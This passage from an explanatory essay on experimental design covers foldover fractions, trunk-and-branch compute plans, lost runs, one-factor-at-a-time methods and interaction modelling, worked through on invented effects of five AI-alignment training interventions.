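With eight runs and a σ of 3, a main effect has a standard error of 2.1 points. Before training starts, the team writes down that it will run the other eight rows if at least two of the five estimates are larger than 4.2 points (two standard errors) in either direction, and stop otherwise.

The rule requires two large estimates because two-factor interactions in Li's survey were far more common when both factors had main effects. A single large estimate is therefore very probably a main effect. With two or more, there is a real chance that an interaction between active factors has distorted another estimate, and only the foldover runs can check this.

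Suppose the true main effects are −4 points for filtering, −12 for aligned documents, −8 for specification documents, −6 for altered prompts and −3 for safety examples. Suppose also that filtering and aligned documents partly duplicate each other, with an interaction of +4 in the halved convention. Apart from noise, the first eight runs would estimate the effect of specification documents as −4, because they add the interaction to the main effect, and the second eight would estimate it as −12, because they subtract it. The average of the two estimates is the true main effect, −8, and half their difference is the interaction, +4. The team would still have to decide whether to attribute the interaction to FA or PE.

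A team that dropped every intervention with a small estimate after eight runs could have dropped the specification documents, which are the second most effective of the five. The team therefore uses the rule only to decide whether to continue, and keeps all five interventions if it does.

With these effects, the team would continue to the second eight runs about 96% of the time. If none of the interventions worked, it would stop 98% of the time and save $280,000. A team with a σ of 6 should raise the threshold to 8.5 points, and one with a σ of 1 could lower it to 1.4.

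### Moving the fine-tuning factors onto branches

The 16 rows contain only eight combinations of F, A and S, each appearing twice with different fine-tuning data. The team can therefore train eight trunks and fine-tune each one in two ways. The next table uses the Manifund proposal's compute estimates for a 3-billion-parameter model of 10,000 GPU-hours for a trunk and 55 for its post-training. It divides the assumed variance of 9 into 5 for differences between trunks and 4 for those between branches.

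| Plan | Trunks | Finished models | GPU-hours | Standard error, F, A and S | Standard error, P and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 16 | 16 | 160,880 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two branches per trunk | 8 | 16 | 80,880 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Four branches per trunk | 8 | 32 | 81,760 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Four branches, every trunk repeated | 16 | 64 | 163,520 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Running two branches from each trunk halves the compute and makes the estimates for the early interventions only slightly less precise. Adding the other two fine-tuning recipes to each trunk increases the compute by about 1% and completes the full factorial. All 32 combinations, which seemed to need too much compute as separate runs, then take about half the original budget, and FA is no longer aliased with PE.

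The last plan is the best use of the whole budget. It takes 1.6% more compute than the 16 separate runs and gives a lower standard error for every effect. If the repeated trunks use two new seeds, it also leaves six comparisons among trunks for estimating noise. The halfway look is still possible, because the four trunks with the first seed contain the first eight rows.

The saving depends on post-training using little compute. If post-training took half the compute of a full run, as it might for a reasoning model, two branches per trunk would save only a quarter, and four branches per trunk would take 20 runs' worth of compute. In that case, the team should keep to the original 16 rows and still share trunks.

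### When runs fail

Large experiments seldom finish exactly as planned. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* planned 242 configurations and completed 167. Twelve timed out, and the researchers deliberately dropped the other 63 after a separate test found that a method of enriching the documents roughly doubled the response time without measurably improving retrieval. They had intended to estimate all 28 interactions between pairs of factors, which required estimating 232 quantities, so 167 configurations were too few. The timeouts alone would have left 230, two short of the number needed.

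*Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria* (2017) measures this risk with the breakdown number, the smallest number of lost runs that can make an effect impossible to estimate. If the team wants to estimate all ten two-factor interactions, the half fraction has a breakdown number of 1, because it has 16 runs and 16 quantities to estimate. After losing one run, the team would have to assume that one interaction is zero before it could estimate the other effects.

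For the 16 rows above, the breakdown number is 4 if the analysis includes only the main effects and the difference between seeds. Losing one run raises the standard error of a main effect from 1.5 to about 1.6 points. The one-factor-at-a-time plan has two runs per intervention. Losing one raises the standard error for that intervention from 2.4 to 3.2 points, and losing both leaves no estimate for it. The other four estimates are unaffected, which is an advantage of that plan.

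Branching makes failures more serious because losing a trunk means losing every run that branches from it. The eight-trunk plan can tolerate the loss of any one trunk. But if the team lost both the trunk for runs 5 and 6 and the trunk for runs 13 and 14, it could no longer separate the effects of F, A and S from the difference between seeds.

The team's written plan for failures has four parts.

1. If hardware fails, resume from the last checkpoint with the same seed and data order.
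2. If a run is lost completely, repeat that combination, not a neighbouring one that seems safer.
3. If a combination makes training diverge every time, report that as a result. Leaving it out would make its interventions look better than they are.
4. Finish all the runs with one seed before starting the other, so that a budget cut after eight runs still leaves a balanced quarter fraction.

If some combinations are still missing at the end, an ordinary regression will produce estimates, but Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, warn that it fills in the missing outcomes through assumptions that are not always transparent. They propose analysing the data as a fractional design that the available combinations can support, or as a more flexible "incomplete factorial". Here, the team could analyse whichever set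 of eight is complete.

Budget cuts may be more common than crashes. Frey (2008), in the MIT lecture *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, describes a farm equipment company that left more than half of its planned experiments unfinished, for reasons including unforeseen changes and pressure on resources. In one case, the third experiment produced a solution that met all the engineers' needs, and they cancelled the rest.

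### The case for changing one thing at a time

Frey uses this experience to defend changing one factor at a time, a method that most statisticians reject. In the adaptive version, the experimenter starts from a baseline, changes one factor, and keeps the change if the result improves before moving to the next factor. Testing five interventions this way takes only six runs, and every run after the first starts from the best recipe so far. A factorial design uses many of its runs on recipes that the developer would never adopt.

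In 1973, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel described when changing one thing at a time can work. In the passage that Frey quotes, the experimenter's effects must be "at least three or four times his average random error per trial". With a σ of 3 points, the threshold is 9 to 12 points, and only one of the five invented effects, the 12 points for aligned documents, is large enough. All five would roughly meet the threshold if σ were 1, when it would be 3 to 4 points, and none would if σ were 6.

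Frey and Hungjen Wang replaced this rule of thumb with theorems in 2006. They assume that main effects and interactions come from normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations M and T. In the halved convention for interactions, the chance that the method gives the first of *k* factors its better setting on average is

½ + (1/π) × arcsin(M / √(M² + (k − 1)T² + 2σ²)).

The 2σ² term is the variance of the difference between two single runs, and the (k − 1)T² term appears because the comparison uses only one setting of the other factors. For the invented effects, M is about 7.3 points and T about 1.3, so the chance is 88% if σ is 1, 81% if σ is 3 and 72% if σ is 6. With 16 balanced runs, it would be 98%, 94% and 88% for the same values of σ.

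The method does better on the final result than on individual factors. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) simulated the method on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments. They compared it with resolution III fractions of the same size and measured how much of the possible improvement each achieved.

| Size of σ relative to the spread caused by the factors | Mild interactions: adaptive, fraction | Strong interactions: adaptive, fraction |
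|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99%, 98% | 85%, 64% |
| 0.4 | 94%, 94% | 77%, 63% |
| 0.7 | 81%, 86% | 67%, 61% |

With the invented effects, the 32 true rates have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so the three rows correspond roughly to a σ of 1, 3 and 6. The invented interaction is mild by the paper's definition, so the two methods would be about equal at a σ of 3. When interactions are strong, the adaptive method is better at all three noise levels because it tests each change within the recipe the experimenter would actually use.

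These results are a good argument for the adaptive method when a team has compute for only six to eight runs. They are weaker evidence about sixteen runs, because Frey and colleagues did not test higher-resolution designs, and the foldover removes the aliasing that hurt the fractional designs. With the adaptive method, a team also has to wait for each result before starting the next run, whereas with the foldover design, a team with a large cluster can train all eight models in a block at once.

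The non-adaptive version, an ordinary ablation table, is still the better choice for a developer who will adopt at most one change. The team could also estimate that change's effect on the existing recipe from the half fraction, but allowing for interactions would mean subtracting four interaction estimates from the main effect. The standard error would then be 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the ablation table.

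The ablation table is a poor choice for a developer who plans to combine several changes. In the invented example, the separate improvements add up to 41 points, but all five interventions together lower the rate by only 33. The discrepancy was much larger in the retrieval study, where the improvement in retrieval quality predicted from the three best individual changes was 47%, but the pipeline that combined them improved by only 17%.

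### The case for running every combination

If runs are inexpensive enough, the team can test every combination of interventions instead of a fraction of them. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned a wide range of base models on many datasets, producing more than 1,000 models. At the $50 per fine-tuning run assumed earlier, 1,000 runs would cost $50,000, less than the cost of two pretraining runs in this example.

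The team should follow that approach for P and E, which have only four combinations. Running 40 of each would cost $8,000. With a σ of 3, the standard error would be 0.5 points for each main effect and 0.9 for the difference of differences.

Those 160 runs wouldn't measure the effects of filtering or either set of documents, though, and if they all started from one checkpoint, their results would apply only to that checkpoint. Harada and colleagues found that some relationships between training data and tasks held across all their base models, while others varied substantially. Running all four fine-tuning recipes on every trunk, as in the last plan of the branching table, is a better way to apply their approach here.

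### The economists' objection

Economists have criticised how researchers analyse factorial experiments. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals. Nineteen used a "short model", which leaves out the interactions. The short model has more power if the interactions are zero but leads to incorrect inferences if they are not. A "long model", which includes every interaction, gives valid inferences.

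In the invented data, filtering has an effect of −8 points without the aligned documents and 0 with them, so a developer who already uses those documents would gain nothing from adding filtering. A short model would give only the main effect, which is the average of the two: −4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. From that estimate, an analyst would probably conclude that filtering works.

The team could still report the misleading average if it tested the interaction first and dropped it when it wasn't significant. The difference of differences is 8 points with a standard error of 3, so the test would miss it about 24% of the time. Chen describes a similar weakness when researchers use a test of the aliased effects to choose between two estimators. The resulting confidence intervals may contain the true value less often than they should.

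Medical researchers have had the same dispute for decades. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace it to two uses of factorial designs. Since 1978, many British trialists have used them to answer several separate questions with the same patients, which works only if the treatments don't interact. The ISIS-2 heart attack trial tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase this way in 17,187 patients. Fisher and Yates, however, recommended factorial experiments partly because they can measure interactions. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that researchers must state which effects they want to estimate before choosing the sample size and the analysis.

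Following that advice makes the estimates moderately less precise in this example. The effect of filtering when the aligned documents are present, or when they are absent, has a standard error √2 times that of the main effect, as Yates pointed out in 1935. That is 2.1 points instead of 1.5, still slightly better than the 2.4 of the ablation table, which measures only the effect without the documents. The long model, which includes every interaction, has 32 quantities, so the team could not fit it to 16 runs. Even with 32 separate runs, its estimate of the effect of one intervention on the bare baseline would have a standard error of 4.2 points.

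A compromise is to decide in advance which interactions the analysis will include. ENACT, a trial of six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive from clinical audits, randomised 638 staff among 32 of the 64 combinations. Its main analysis included all the two-factor interactions and a prespecified half of the three-factor interactions. The alignment team could likewise commit to reporting FA and the four interactions with S, whether or not they are significant. In the original 16 rows, it would have to label FA as "FA or PE". With four branches on every trunk, it could report the effect of filtering separately for models with and without the aligned documents.
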